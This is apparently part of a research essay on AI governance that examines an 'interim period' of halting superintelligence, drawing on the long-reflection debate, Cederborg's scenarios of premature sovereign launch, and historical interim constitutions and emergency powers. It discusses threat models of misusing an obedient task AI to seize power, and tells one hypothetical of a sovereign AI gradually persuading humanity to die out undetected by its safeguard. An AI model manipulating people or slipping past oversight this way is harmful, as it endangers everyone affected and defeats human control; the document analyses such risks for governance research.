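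The people the restrictions affect can say exactly what they lost, such as a product or a research topic, but a prevented disaster looks the same as a danger that never existed. The burden would also grow, because better algorithms would force inspectors to track smaller groups of chips or restrict more research (section 4). A university laboratory that needed no permit in the first year might need one by the fifteenth. Governments would be asking for more as people's memory of the original danger faded.

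Some countries would bear the burdens of the interim period without having made any of the decisions. A government that joined Scher and colleagues' draft treaty for access to AI infrastructure would have to enforce American and Chinese rules at home, and its citizens would suffer the sanctions if it refused.

### The long reflection

The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have the most ambitious idea of what the interim period would be for. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *What is existential security*, divides humanity's future into three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving our potential. Existential security means that the risk of an existential catastrophe is low and stays low. In a passage that opens *For A Deep Reflection*, Ord writes that people would then have time to reflect on "what we truly desire".

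*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) quotes interviews in which MacAskill explains his reasons. Aristotle thought harder about ethics than almost anyone and still defended slavery, so people today are probably making similarly serious moral mistakes without noticing. An irreversible decision, such as how to settle other star systems, could spread those mistakes across the universe. MacAskill imagines ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, which he compares to thinking before choosing a career. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is 0.001 per cent of its life, and the same share of an 80-year life is about seven hours.

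He hopes people would find a goal that very different value systems could all support. If some disagreements persisted, people might compromise, with part of civilisation devoted to art and flourishing and another to pure bliss. He also considers giving each living person a share of the universe, perhaps 1,000 galaxies, and letting them trade. He thinks this would go fairly well, but if there is a correct moral view, many owners might miss it.

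Meanwhile, people would make as few permanent decisions as possible. They could still end poverty, learn more science, become more empathetic and cooperate better, because almost every moral view counts these as improvements. AI could supply moral arguments, but people would judge them, at least at first. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient AIs to work out what is right and then do it.

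How long this would take is anyone's guess. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes estimates that range from centuries to millions of years. *What is existential security* points out that even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain over a long enough time, and the same arithmetic applies to the collapse of the interim. If the chance of collapse is the same every year, it has to be below the following levels for the interim to have a 90 per cent chance of lasting:

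| Length of the interim | Example | Highest yearly chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | ControlAI's halt | 1 in 190 |
| 300 years | Ord's "centuries (or more)" | 1 in 2,800 |
| 10,000 years | MacAskill's debate | 1 in 95,000 |
| 1 million years | MacAskill's longest suggestion | 1 in 9.5 million |

These figures are too pessimistic if institutions become more reliable with age or if people can restore a halt that has lapsed. But it is hard to name a political arrangement that could safely be assumed to match even the second row, so the longer versions of the interim depend on people improving their institutions enormously after it begins.

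Ord and MacAskill also seem to picture different interims. In the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Ord wrote in 2026 that he intended the reflection to come before superintelligence, and thought MacAskill did too. In Ord's view, an ideally managed world would develop safer, narrower tools like Wikipedia and theorem-proving software. But in interviews MacAskill describes "lapdog AIs" already running the economy, which implies something much more powerful. Both versions require people to keep superintelligence from being built, but in MacAskill's they also have to live for millennia alongside an obedient AI that could do almost anything its owners asked.

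### Are people good enough at reflecting?

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) objects that the name "long reflection" makes the problem sound like a lack of time. Dai thinks humans are too flawed to build or oversee very powerful AI, or to serve as the source of its values. People are bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, don't realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and fall for flattery and plausible-sounding arguments. Correcting these flaws could take a very long time and might not succeed. Dai finds hope in the progress humanity has somehow made on them over the centuries, which might continue if nobody gains the power to stop it permanently.

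Ord replied that he saw the two ideas as parts of the same thing, but he and Dai disagree about the order. Ord wants to "put out the current fires" before settling down to think, and expects most later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice them. Dai thinks humanity cannot be secure until it has mostly corrected itself, because in the early stages it could go off course or end the process out of collective overconfidence. If Dai is right, the interim is weakest at the beginning, when those who have just gained the power to secure the world are in charge.

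Ord's optimism rests on about 3,000 years of moral and intellectual progress, often under terrible conditions. But a commenter suggested that people's deeper motives hardly changed, and that society changed because machines made it easier to live without slaves and television made it more rewarding to look kind in public. In that case, a halt that slowed technology might also slow moral progress. A commenter on *Decoupling deliberation from competition* similarly worries that people who no longer had to compete might forget how to argue well, since the intellectual habits of the European Enlightenment spread largely through conquest, or through other societies copying them to avoid being conquered.

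### Hanson's objection

Hanson argues that people couldn't keep their options open for centuries without controlling nearly everything. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes his core argument, that many small choices are correlated and within a few decades add up to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. For example, nobody voted to rebuild the world's cities around the car, but undoing that would now cost trillions. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much stronger coordination than preventing nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such coordination would deserve to be called "world government".

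Hanson also expects that people would get used to a static world of debate, and that many would come to think it was ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could veto every proposal to do so, and it might never end. He accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

Ord calls this a straw man. He says that neither he nor MacAskill wants to ban all new technology until the reflection is over. They would let ordinary life keep changing and delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people were sure that the risk was low, had found a safer version, or knew that the risk was unavoidable.

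This answers much of the objection, but someone has to decide what counts as radical. One participant in the discussion of Hanson's article argued that governments could hardly fund Alzheimer's research and drugs that clear out aged cells, then spend thousands of years forbidding anyone to live past 120 while philosophers debated whether people should be ageless. A technology that most people want for themselves is much harder to delay than superintelligence, which few can build and many fear. Another participant suggested allowing changes that are extremely hard to reverse and forbidding only those that are impossible to reverse. But someone pointed out in reply that perhaps nothing except extinction is impossible to reverse if people were willing to sacrifice enough.

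Another reply to Hanson is that people can live in a nearly static society, since they did for most of history. But people in those societies mostly didn't know about the inventions they were missing. During a halt, everyone would know that superintelligence was possible, and some would know roughly how to build it.

Hanson and his critics also disagree about which futures are bad. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by fast, numerous emulations of human brains, and some of his critics think such a world would contain almost nothing of value. He replied that it contains much that he values, and that he would prefer even an unconstrained version of it to a period of reflection that never ended. Someone who thinks that world would be a catastrophe can accept everything he says about stagnation and still want to wait.

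In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, Stocker doubts that people would keep waiting even if they agreed they should. A reflection of 10,000 years would require about 500 generations to give up benefits for descendants more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Whoever left first to settle space might gain a galaxy, and people who expect someone to leave have less reason to stay. Stocker concludes that only an authoritarian system could hold everyone in place.

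The argument is weaker for a halt on superintelligence than for a ban on space travel. A group that built a misaligned superintelligence would probably die with everyone else, so only groups that think they can align one would want to break the halt. But the halt is meant to allow progress on alignment, and as researchers made that progress, more groups would think they could. The incentive to break the halt would be strongest near its end.

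### A temptation that lasts as long as the AI does

If a task AI secured the world, somebody would have to control it throughout the interim, so the moral hazard that Arbital warns of would last just as long. Its director could be tempted to misuse it at any time, such as after losing an election or quarreling with a rival. The makers of a sovereign may be tempted to write their own preferences into its goals, but at that point they may not yet have much more power than anyone else, and the sovereign stops taking orders after launch.

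Suppose the makers of a sovereign have a 10 per cent chance of corrupting it during development, and the holders of a task AI have a 1 per cent chance of abusing it each year. The cumulative chance of abuse passes the sovereign's 10 per cent after 11 years, and reaches 18 per cent after 20 years and 63 per cent after a century. People might recover from some abuses of a task AI, whereas a corrupted sovereign would probably be permanent. But the holders could also abuse a task AI by having it build a corrupted sovereign.

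Even well-meaning holders could go wrong. Section 2 described Dai's worry that human judgement might fail under sudden new powers. Someone easily swayed by flattery and clever arguments would be talking every day to a system that could produce both on request. A director who asked for the best case for keeping emergency powers another year would get a persuasive one, perhaps much more persuasive than the evidence justified. Ordinary moral rules might also stop working. For example, asking the people affected no longer protects them if the person asking has an AI that can word the question so that they say yes.

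The interim also weakens two of the usual checks on anyone who wants to seize power. A would-be dictator needs soldiers, tax officials and engineers, and any of them can refuse. An AI that could do their jobs would make those refusals matter much less. Rivals with their own AI could normally resist, but a halt is meant to prevent them from having it. So the more effective the halt is, the more everyone else depends on the people who still control such AI to behave well.

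Dividing the authority among several governments can make abuse less likely, but it also makes legitimate orders more likely to fail. Suppose five governments must all approve each order, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all five will approve it is 1 in 100,000. But if each also has a 5 per cent chance of refusing a legitimate order, for example because the violator is an ally, about 23 per cent of legitimate orders will fail. The decisions also wouldn't be fully independent, especially if all five governments faced the same crisis and took advice from the same AI.

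Other remedies have drawbacks too. The holders could restrict the AI to a fixed list of tasks, open its records to outsiders, or require human staff for important steps. Each measure would make abuse harder but would also slow enforcement. A treaty that relied on inspectors and existing AI would avoid most of this problem, which is a good reason to use a task AI only if the treaty would fail without one.

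### Unlimited time that runs out

Everyone in charge could be honest and careful and still launch a sovereign too soon. Thomas Cederborg, who found the flaw in the parliamentary version of CEV described in section 2, calls the cause *internal time pressure*, an incentive to launch early because of rivalry among those in charge. His main example, in *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time*, relies on very generous assumptions.

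1. A group of enhanced humans keeps improving its enhancement method. As a precaution, it tries each new version on only a quarter of its members.
2. The group launches a limited AI that uploads them, permanently removes the threat from every competing project, and gives them as much time to think as they want. It also keeps them calm and sane.
3. A majority vote can launch a sovereign. A majority can also take away a member's vote, in case an enhancement has harmful side effects.
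4. The group already has a popular design for a sovereign, with no known flaws. It plans to study the design for a long time before deciding.
5. The newest generation realises that its enhancement has changed its values. For example, its members may have come to think that fragile plans are bad in themselves, even where failure would be harmless and trial and error would be fun.
6. The others could find out at any time and take away its vote. If the group kept to the plan, the newest generation would then have no say in how the sovereign interprets people's wishes, resolves disagreements or can be switched off.
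7. So it campaigns for a launch now. It accepts a risk that the design has a hidden flaw, because the alternative is to lose its influence for certain.

Its members may be very persuasive, since selecting people who explain new ideas well also selects for persuasiveness. They would also have good arguments, and could warn that a later generation might hide a change in its values, as they are doing themselves.

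The group has the skill to build the sovereign but may not be good at judging what it should aim for. Cederborg compares this to the difference between putting a man on the moon and predicting how the programme will affect society. The flaw in the parliamentary proposal went unnoticed for years.

The newest generation has a quarter of the votes, so it can win a simple majority by persuading just over a third of the other voters. A two-thirds rule would raise the share it must persuade to 56 per cent, and a 90 per cent rule would raise it to 87 per cent. Higher thresholds help, but they would not remove the reason to rush.

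A waiting period might remove the incentive to rush. If the group had to repeat any launch vote after, say, 1,000 years of its members' own thinking time, the others would have time to notice that the newest generation's values had changed, and that generation would gain nothing by rushing. The delay would do almost no harm, because the group has unlimited time. The group could also promise that members who admitted to changed values would keep some say in the final design. Or it could stop enhancing people, though it might then never become good enough at judging designs.

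The scenario also requires that the newest members can see a change in their values that nobody else can. Uploaded minds are software, so the others might be able to examine them, unless the group had a rule protecting mental privacy. Cederborg concedes that every detail makes the story less likely. He uses it to show that anyone who thinks it is safe to put off examining goals for a sovereign has to rule out every such path. We can't infer from one possible path how probable the whole set is, but it is common in politics for a faction that expects to lose influence to have the votes for a decision that would make its present influence permanent.

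### A majority that expects to lose

In Cederborg's second case, which involves no uploads or hidden changes, the limited AI belongs to a large population of ordinary people. Launching a sovereign requires two-thirds of the votes in a referendum. More than two-thirds currently support one design, but a minority with different values grows every year, so the majority may decide to launch while it still has enough votes.

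If support stood at 70 per cent and fell by half a point a year, to use illustrative numbers, it would drop below two-thirds in under seven years. The limited AI might be able to protect everyone for centuries, but the majority would have only that long to get what it wants. A higher threshold would not prevent this, because a group at 92 per cent and falling would face the same choice under a 90 per cent rule.

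A rule requiring two-thirds support in two referendums 30 years apart would work better. The majority in the example would gain nothing by rushing the first vote, because it would have fallen to 55 per cent by the second. A design with steady or growing support could still pass. But the majority could try to repeal the rule while it had the votes, so the rule would have to be harder to change than an ordinary law. The majority might also try to reverse its decline by controlling schools or immigration, which would be slower and less final than a launch but would still do some harm.

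Governments would also have deadlines. In *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)*, Cederborg and Chi Nguyen imagine that the AI holding back other projects belongs to a coalition of countries that are normally adversaries, and that using it requires consensus. If an election in one country might bring in a government that wants to leave, the others might fear the coalition's collapse more than an imperfect sovereign, and launch one before the vote. Some leaders might want to settle the matter before their term ended. If a method of keeping AI obedient had worked on the limited system, they might also hope it would work on a sovereign, and find out only after launch that it didn't.

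The coalition needs only a sovereign design that looks good enough, a date after which it may lose control, and no rule against acting before then. The first condition is the easiest to prevent. Cederborg and Nguyen want researchers to look for flaws in proposed goals now, because a clear account of how a goal leads to disaster might make even a desperate majority hesitate. This could work even if researchers never find a good goal. But if they worked for years and found no flaw in one proposal, its supporters could take that as permission to launch.

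Late safeguards might not help much. In another of Cederborg's stories, researchers have made great progress, and only one of the goals they are discussing has an undetected flaw. That goal is to maximise the sum of everyone's preferences, rescaled so that each person's vary by the same amount. The resulting AI gives people long and happy lives but gradually persuades them to die out over a few dozen generations. The designers had added a *last judge*, an idealised version of a person, and given it the power to veto the outcome. But the idealisation produced an anxious mind that hated to object, and almost everyone in the future it examined was happy, so it did not veto the outcome.

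### What becomes fixed while everyone waits

People may settle many of the questions the interim was supposed to leave open, even if nobody launches a sovereign. Stocker argues that this starts before the reflection does, because ending the risk of nuclear war might take a world government or a single dominant power, and whether to have one is the kind of question people were supposed to reflect on. The EA Forum's entry *Long reflection* gives a more general criticism, that reducing existential risk and keeping options open constantly conflict, so it may not make sense to treat them as separate stages.

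Ord accepts that removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards is a simplification. The conflict is also a matter of degree, because some measures are easier to undo than others. Governments can dissolve a chip-tracking inspectorate far more easily than a world state, and abandon a treaty more easily than reverse inherited changes to human DNA. A plan can keep more options open by starting with the measures that are easiest to undo and moving to others only when those fail.

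An AI that enforces the halt would commit humanity to more. Cederborg and Nguyen point out that it can reliably shut down all bad AI projects only if it has a definition of a bad project. If the definition is vague, people have to decide the hard cases and may get them wrong, while an exact definition means that whoever wrote it has already decided for everyone. Similarly, they say, an AI that helps people work out "what we want" needs some way to handle disagreements between people who also disagree about how to settle them, and different methods lead to very different futures.

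Borders and rulers could become fixed in the same way. Suppose the operators told their AI to prevent dangerous projects while disturbing the existing order as little as possible. A revolution or a declaration of independence disturbs the existing order, and either could change who controls a data centre. The AI, or cautious officials acting on its advice, would therefore have a reason to side with whichever government was in power. After 40 years, the world might still have the borders and many of the ruling parties that happened to exist when the halt began.

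Values could become fixed without anyone enforcing them. If Aristotle defended slavery because his society depended on it, Stocker asks, why wouldn't the philosophers of the long reflection defend whatever theirs depended on? If the halt relied on constant surveillance, people who grew up with it might see privacy as an odd concern of their ancestors. A commenter on Dai's essay adds that the order in which people learn things affects what they conclude, so slightly different versions of the same reflection could end in fierce disagreement. AI advisers could also narrow the range of moral views. Cederborg and Nguyen note that developers already train models to follow particular moral ideas, and if billions of people discussed ethics with the same few models, those ideas would have a great advantage.

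So an interim may preserve less choice than its supporters expect. MichaelA also quotes Lukas Gloor, who makes this point about futures with a great deal of suffering. Gloor argues that a world run by careful, modest people who change their minds when they learn something new would probably avoid most of those futures anyway, and that the danger comes from worlds where the outcome becomes irreversible before such people are in charge. He still thinks keeping options open has some value, but much less than its advocates usually claim.

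The usual protection against lock-in is an expiry date. If the halt ends after a fixed term unless governments renew it, a small group can't use a veto to make it permanent, the outcome Hanson feared. But Cederborg's coalition would be most tempted to launch just before the halt was due to expire. If each renewal has a 5 per cent chance of failing or provoking an early launch, a 40-year interim with five-year terms would need seven renewals and have a 70 per cent chance of surviving them all. With 20-year terms it would need only one and have a 95 per cent chance, but a mistake in the rules or a ruler's abuse of them could then last four times as long before the next vote.

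## What do provisional governments, emergency powers and interim constitutions show?

An interim period would give some people power over everyone else on the understanding that they would give it up after a limited time. Countries have made similar arrangements after revolutions, civil wars and disasters. Some ended them roughly on schedule. Others still live under rules meant to last a few years, and a few lost their temporary government to a coup or a dictator.

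Yossi Shain and Juan Linz's *Between States* (1995) sorts interim governments by who runs them: opponents of the fallen regime (a provisional government), the old rulers and their opponents together (power-sharing), outgoing rulers acting as caretakers, or the United Nations. A project that secured the world alone with a task AI would resemble a revolutionary provisional government, since it would answer to nobody until it chose to. A treaty between the main powers would be closer to power-sharing, where each side can block the other.

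### South Africa's handover

In the early 1990s South Africa's white-minority government and the African National Congress (ANC), the largest liberation movement, disagreed about who should write a new constitution. The ANC wanted an elected assembly, which it expected to dominate. The government wanted guarantees before it gave up power. In 1993 the negotiating parties agreed on an interim constitution and 34 principles that the final constitution would have to satisfy, on matters such as fundamental rights, independent courts and the powers of the provinces.

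The interim constitution took effect on 27 April 1994, when the first election open to adults of all races began. It laid down the route to a final text:

1. The two houses of the new Parliament sat together as a Constitutional Assembly. They had two years to pass a text by a two-thirds majority.
2. If they failed, a panel of experts would suggest compromises. A simple majority could then put a text to a referendum, where it would need 60 per cent.
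3. If the referendum failed too, the president would dissolve Parliament, and a newly elected assembly would get one more year.
4. A new Constitutional Court would compare any text with the 34 principles. No text could take effect until the court certified it, and the Assembly couldn't change the principles or remove this requirement.

The Assembly passed a text on 8 May 1996, just inside the deadline. On 6 September the court refused to certify it. The judges found that most of it complied but that, among other faults, it protected the bill of rights too weakly against amendment and gave the provinces substantially less power than the interim constitution had. The Assembly revised the text, the court certified it on 4 December, and it took effect on 4 February 1997.

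The court's refusal is the most impressive part, because the ANC, which had won about 63 per cent of the vote in 1994, accepted it. The judges had been appointed by the ANC's leader, Nelson Mandela, while he was president. The court was independent of the Assembly but not of the country's politics, and its authority depended on the parties' willingness to obey it. They had a strong reason to obey, since neither side could have won outright by force. The court's job was also manageable, because its judges could read the whole text and check it clause by clause.

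### Temporary rules that stayed

West Germany's founders called their constitution a "Basic Law" because they didn't want to make the division of Germany look permanent. It came into force in May 1949. Under Article 146, it would lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people took effect, but the article set no date for this. When Germany reunified in 1990, the East German states joined West Germany under another article, which was quicker. Parliament kept a revised Article 146, and the Basic Law is still in force after 77 years.

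Israel's declaration of independence, in May 1948, called for an elected assembly to adopt a constitution by 1 October. The country was at war and didn't elect the assembly until January 1949. The assembly then became the ordinary parliament, the Knesset, whose members disagreed about whether to have a constitution. On 13 June 1950 they adopted a compromise named after one of them, Yizhar Harari. A committee would draft the constitution one chapter at a time, each as a separate "basic law", and the chapters would eventually form the whole. The resolution had no deadline. The Knesset passed the first basic law in 1958, and Israel still has no complete constitution. The Knesset can also change most basic laws by an ordinary majority, so it largely controls the rules meant to bind it.

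Hungary's experience illustrates the risk of leaving the second stage open. As Zulueta-Fülscher (2015) notes in *Interim Constitutions*, a study for the intergovernmental organisation International IDEA, Hungary's interim constitution of 1989 became permanent after an attempt to write its successor failed. This left the constitution open to replacement by whoever first had the votes. In 2010 one party alliance won more than two-thirds of the seats in parliament, and the following year it adopted a new constitution without the opposition's support. A long interim with no exit condition might similarly leave the launch of a sovereign to the first faction able to carry it out.

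Temporary rules that become permanent aren't always a failure. Most Germans have been content to keep the Basic Law, and people who never want an autonomous superintelligence built would be delighted with an AI treaty that lasted as well as the Basic Law has. But Eritrea has also kept the interim rules it adopted in 1992, and its government has never put into effect the permanent constitution ratified in 1997. Whether interim rules that last are good for people depends on how good they were to begin with, so drafters should probably assume that their rules will be permanent.

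Research on constitutions supports this assumption. The legal scholar Ozan Varol, interviewed by Scholastica, attributes "constitutional stickiness" to the difficulty of change and to drafters' preference for what they know. Zulueta-Fülscher cites an estimate that constitutions match their previous versions by 81 per cent after being replaced or amended. Among 21 interim constitutions that had a successor, the new text very rarely changed whether the country was a republic or a monarchy, federal or unitary, presidential or parliamentary. If the United States and China set up a two-member council to run an AI halt, other countries should therefore expect the two to keep much of that control under any later arrangement.

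### Temporary rule that lost control

Russia's Provisional Government took office in March 1917, after Tsar Nicholas II abdicated. It promised to let an elected Constituent Assembly decide the country's future, so it put off the largest questions, including how to redistribute land. It also kept Russia in the First World War. In June it set the election for September, then in August moved it to November. The Bolsheviks overthrew it on 7 November, 18 days before voting began. They let the election go ahead and won about a quarter of the vote. In January 1918 they allowed the Assembly to meet once, then dissolved it.

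The government may have been right that only an elected body should settle such questions, but peasants who wanted land and soldiers who wanted peace were unwilling to wait for one. An AI halt would face a similar problem if it delayed things people urgently wanted, such as cures, by leaving the decision to a later, better-informed body.

The Roman Republic had a much better way of limiting temporary power that worked for about three centuries. In a crisis, one of the consuls (the two chief officials) could name a dictator for a particular job, such as fighting a war or holding an election. The dictator served for at most six months and was expected to resign earlier if he finished the job. According to Roman tradition, Cincinnatus defeated an enemy army in 458 BC and went home after about two weeks.

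Nobody held the Roman dictatorship between 202 and 82 BC, when Sulla revived it after winning a civil war. A new law gave him the job of writing laws and putting the state in order, with no time limit. He still resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar used the office for 11 days in 49 BC, mainly to hold elections, but took it for ten years in 46 BC and for life early in 44 BC. A group of senators killed him on 15 March that year.

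The dictator's job changed along with the term. Defeating an army is a bounded goal in the sense of section 1, because it can be completed. Putting the state in order is open-ended, and a dictator who wants to stay can always point to disorder that remains. People enforcing an AI halt could have either kind of job. They could finish closing every unlicensed data centre, at least for a time, but they could never finish keeping the world safe from AI.

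### Emergencies that governments renew

Many modern emergencies have end dates that the people in power can move. Egypt's state of emergency lasted from 1981 until 2012, as Good Authority's *Will governments use pandemic emergency orders to expand their powers indefinitely?* recounts. Egypt's 2014 constitution limited emergencies to three months and allowed one three-month extension if two-thirds of parliament agreed. The government declared an emergency in 2017 and stayed under emergency rule almost continuously until 2021 by letting each emergency lapse briefly after about six months and then declaring another. A limit on extensions is therefore not enough without a rule against declaring a new emergency right after the old one lapses.

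In the United States, President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in 1950, which his successors used to justify sending troops to Vietnam. In 1976 Congress passed a law to end old emergencies and make new ones expire after a year. But the president can renew an emergency by publishing a notice, and every later president has renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. At first Congress could end an emergency by itself, but a 1983 Supreme Court ruling forced it to change the law, and the president can now veto its decision. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so 34 of the 100 senators are enough to keep an emergency in force.

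Temple University's *Permanent Emergency* describes an "exit problem" in constitutions, which explain who may declare an emergency, when and how, but don't deal well enough with how it should end. According to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of a book by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, slightly under 19 per cent of 153 constitutions in 1979 both limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature to approve any extension. By 2017 the figure was 35.9 per cent.

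### What the comparative studies found

Interim constitutions fairly often lead to permanent ones. Zulueta-Fülscher counted 30 adopted between 1990 and 2015. By September 2015, 18 of them had led to a final constitution, three had given way to another interim one, and nine were still in force. The 21 that had ended lasted 3.5 years on average, but this figure leaves out the slowest cases, such as Eritrea's interim rules, which were already 23 years old. The average for all 30 up to 2015 was about 4.2 years and still rising.

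These periods are much shorter than the ones two-stage plans need. Of the interim constitutions that had ended, Rwanda's lasted longest, at about ten years, which is half as long as ControlAI's proposed halt. It was hardly a success, since the genocide began soon after the parties signed the accords it was based on. Of the 18 to 20 countries that adopted an interim constitution during or after a conflict, 14 went back to fighting or never stopped. Zulueta-Fülscher doesn't blame the constitutions for this, because countries that need one are often already in serious trouble.

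About a third of the interim constitutions set no deadline, and parties sometimes missed the deadlines in the others. Nepal's assembly had two years to write a constitution. It extended the deadline four times, until the Supreme Court refused to allow another extension. A second assembly missed its deadline too, but approved a constitution in September 2015, eight years after the interim one. Nepal's civil war did not resume during that time. Chad, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Libya and Yemen also missed deadlines, and fighting continued or soon resumed in all four.

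Short deadlines can do harm as well. Iraq wrote its interim law in early 2004 and approved a permanent constitution in October 2005. The tight schedule largely excluded the Sunni community from key parts of the process, and many Sunnis turned against the constitution. Zulueta-Fülscher recommends setting deadlines, along with procedures for extending them and for handling missed ones.

Researchers have much more data on emergencies. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) examined 853 declarations and classed 115 of them, about 13 per cent, as unlawful. These include emergencies that a government had no right to declare, those in which it broke the rules, and those that ran past their legal limit, so the total doesn't show how many ran over. Autocratic governments broke the rules more often than democratic ones. A 2024 version of the paper adds that unlawful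 emergencies were more likely after political turmoil than after natural disasters. An AI crisis would probably be more like political turmoil, since the threat would come from rivals and people would disagree about whether it was real.

*Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2024), another chapter of the same book, measures how quickly civil liberties and the quality of institutions returned to their earlier levels across 850 emergencies. A fair share of countries recovered very quickly, but others took much longer, and some may never recover in practice. Recovery was slower where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency.

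Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, studied natural disasters in up to 122 countries between 1990 and 2011. They scored each constitution on how much power an emergency gives the government and how easily the government can declare one. After allowing for the number of people affected, they found that more people died where the government gained more power, the opposite of what they had expected. Basic rights also suffered more where emergencies were easier to declare. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext. These findings weaken the argument that emergency powers save lives and so may be worth a slow recovery, but they are correlations and may partly reflect other differences between the countries, such as how well they had prepared.

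In *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. A hypothetical democracy with a 4 per cent chance of eroding in a normal year would have a 7 per cent chance in a year under emergency. In Turkey, one of their examples, the government planned a three-month emergency in 2016 but kept it until July 2018, after President Erdoğan had won re-election.

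The estimate isn't very firm, because an earlier version, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), put the increase at 59 per cent. The causation could also run the other way, since leaders who already want to weaken democracy have a reason to declare emergencies.

*This time is different?* reports that in the first wave of Covid-19, the power a government stood to gain was the main factor in whether it declared an emergency, while the severity of the epidemic made no difference. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2026), in *Covid and the Constitution*, found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely among democracies this time, and that the risk was higher where the rule of law was stronger. One possible reason is that governments with stricter rules have more ways to break them. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali also found that emergencies were more often unconstitutional where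 a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. Leaders in a hurry may skip the extra step. If so, an AI treaty that required many approvals for urgent enforcement might lead its members to act without them.

### What an end date does

The simplest way to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent is to make them expire. Gersen (2007) explains in *Temporary Legislation* that a temporary law differs from a permanent one only in what happens if legislators do nothing. The difference is large because legislators need broad agreement to act. Suppose the House of Representatives, the Senate and the president must all agree to pass or repeal a law, and each has an independent, even chance of still wanting it in five years. A permanent law would have a 7 in 8 chance of surviving, since all three would have to agree to repeal it, while a temporary law would have a 1 in 8 chance, since all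 three would have to agree to renew it.

Requiring a power to be renewed regularly is an old idea. The US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time, and Alexander Hamilton argued in 1787 that this would force Congress to reconsider the army regularly and give opponents a chance to warn the public. He thought a conspiracy against the public would be much harder to keep up if the people behind it had to win a new vote every time. Gersen finds this plausible but not obviously right, because legislators may examine a renewal less carefully than a new law.

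Legislators do sometimes let temporary laws expire. Congress let a ten-year ban on certain assault weapons lapse in 2004, but in 2006 it renewed most of the temporary provisions of the Patriot Act, its response to the attacks of September 2001. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* argues that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that would return without the temporary one, not on the temporary policy itself. If the same holds for an AI halt, governments would decide whether to renew it based on how much they feared an unrestricted race. A halt could then work as intended and still lapse, because its success had made the race seem less frightening.

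Kysar (2011) argues that expiry dates don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more favourable but says that they work best when lawmakers might really let the law lapse and must actively choose to renew it. Otherwise the date becomes symbolic, as it has for the US national emergency over Iran.

Expiry dates may not make a measure easier to pass, either. Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, asked 1,639 American adults to read a proposed law that had no end date, a fixed one, or one that depended on an evaluation. End dates didn't increase support overall. They made liberals more willing to accept conservative laws, but conservatives were no more willing to accept liberal ones. An AI halt would divide people differently, so the political pattern may not carry over, but supporters shouldn't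 assume that adding a 20-year limit will help win over sceptics.

### Which features seem to matter

| Temporary rule | End date | Who could move it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman dictatorship, before 202 BC | Six months at most | By custom, nobody | Dictators stepped down |
| Sulla's dictatorship, 82 BC | None | Not applicable | He resigned by choice |
| Russia's Provisional Government, 1917 | An election date | The government | Postponed, then overthrown |
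| West Germany's Basic Law, 1949 | None | Not applicable | Still in force |
| Israel's Harari resolution, 1950 | None | Not applicable | Still incomplete |
| US emergency over Iran, 1979 | One year | The president | Still in force |
| South Africa's interim constitution, 1994 | Two years to pass a final text | Two-thirds of the Assembly, more than any party had | Replaced in 1997 |
| Nepal's interim constitution, 2007 | Two years to draft a final text | The assembly, until a court stopped it | Replaced in 2015 |

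Eight cases chosen because they are well known can't prove which features cause temporary power to end well. South Africa may have had good rules because its leaders already wanted a settlement, and Sulla gave up power without any rule requiring it. Still, five features recur in the cases that went well or are missing from those that went badly.

South African politicians had a fixed deadline, and if they had missed it and still failed to agree afterwards, they would eventually have faced a new election. The Knesset faced no such consequence under the Harari resolution.

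*A job that can be finished.* Roman dictators usually had one, and Sulla and Caesar didn't.

The 34 principles, agreed beforehand, let a minority give up power without knowing exactly what the majority would write. They worked because they were specific enough to enforce in court. A principle like "Make AI benefit everyone" would be too vague for a court to apply.

The South African court, acting as an outside certifier, could reject the constitutional text but couldn't write its own, so it gained little by refusing. Zulueta-Fülscher warns that courts make good guarantors only where people already trust them. In Libya, a Supreme Court ruling that an election was unconstitutional helped set off a new phase of the civil war.

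The rule with the clearest support is that no one may extend their own term. Egypt's rulers, American presidents and Nepal's first assembly all extended arrangements that benefited them, and requiring someone else to approve any extension would have constrained all of them.

When an ordinary emergency expires, the country returns to its normal laws, which are usually the safer option, but the end of an AI halt would restart the race to build superintelligence. So the powers of the people who enforce the halt should probably lapse unless others renew them, while the ban itself should continue unless people agree to lift it.

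The default strongly affects whether a ban survives. Suppose each of five governments has an independent 80 per cent chance of wanting to keep the ban. If all five must vote to renew it, it has about a 33 per cent chance of surviving. If it continues until all five agree to end it, the chance is over 99.9 per cent. A ban that hard to end could easily become permanent, like the Basic Law. But separating the ban from the body that enforces it would at least let people replace the enforcers without reopening the race.

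### Where the comparison fails

These precedents are most useful for understanding the interim institutions, which would be run largely by human officials with unusual powers. They are much less useful for understanding the launch of an autonomous superintelligence.

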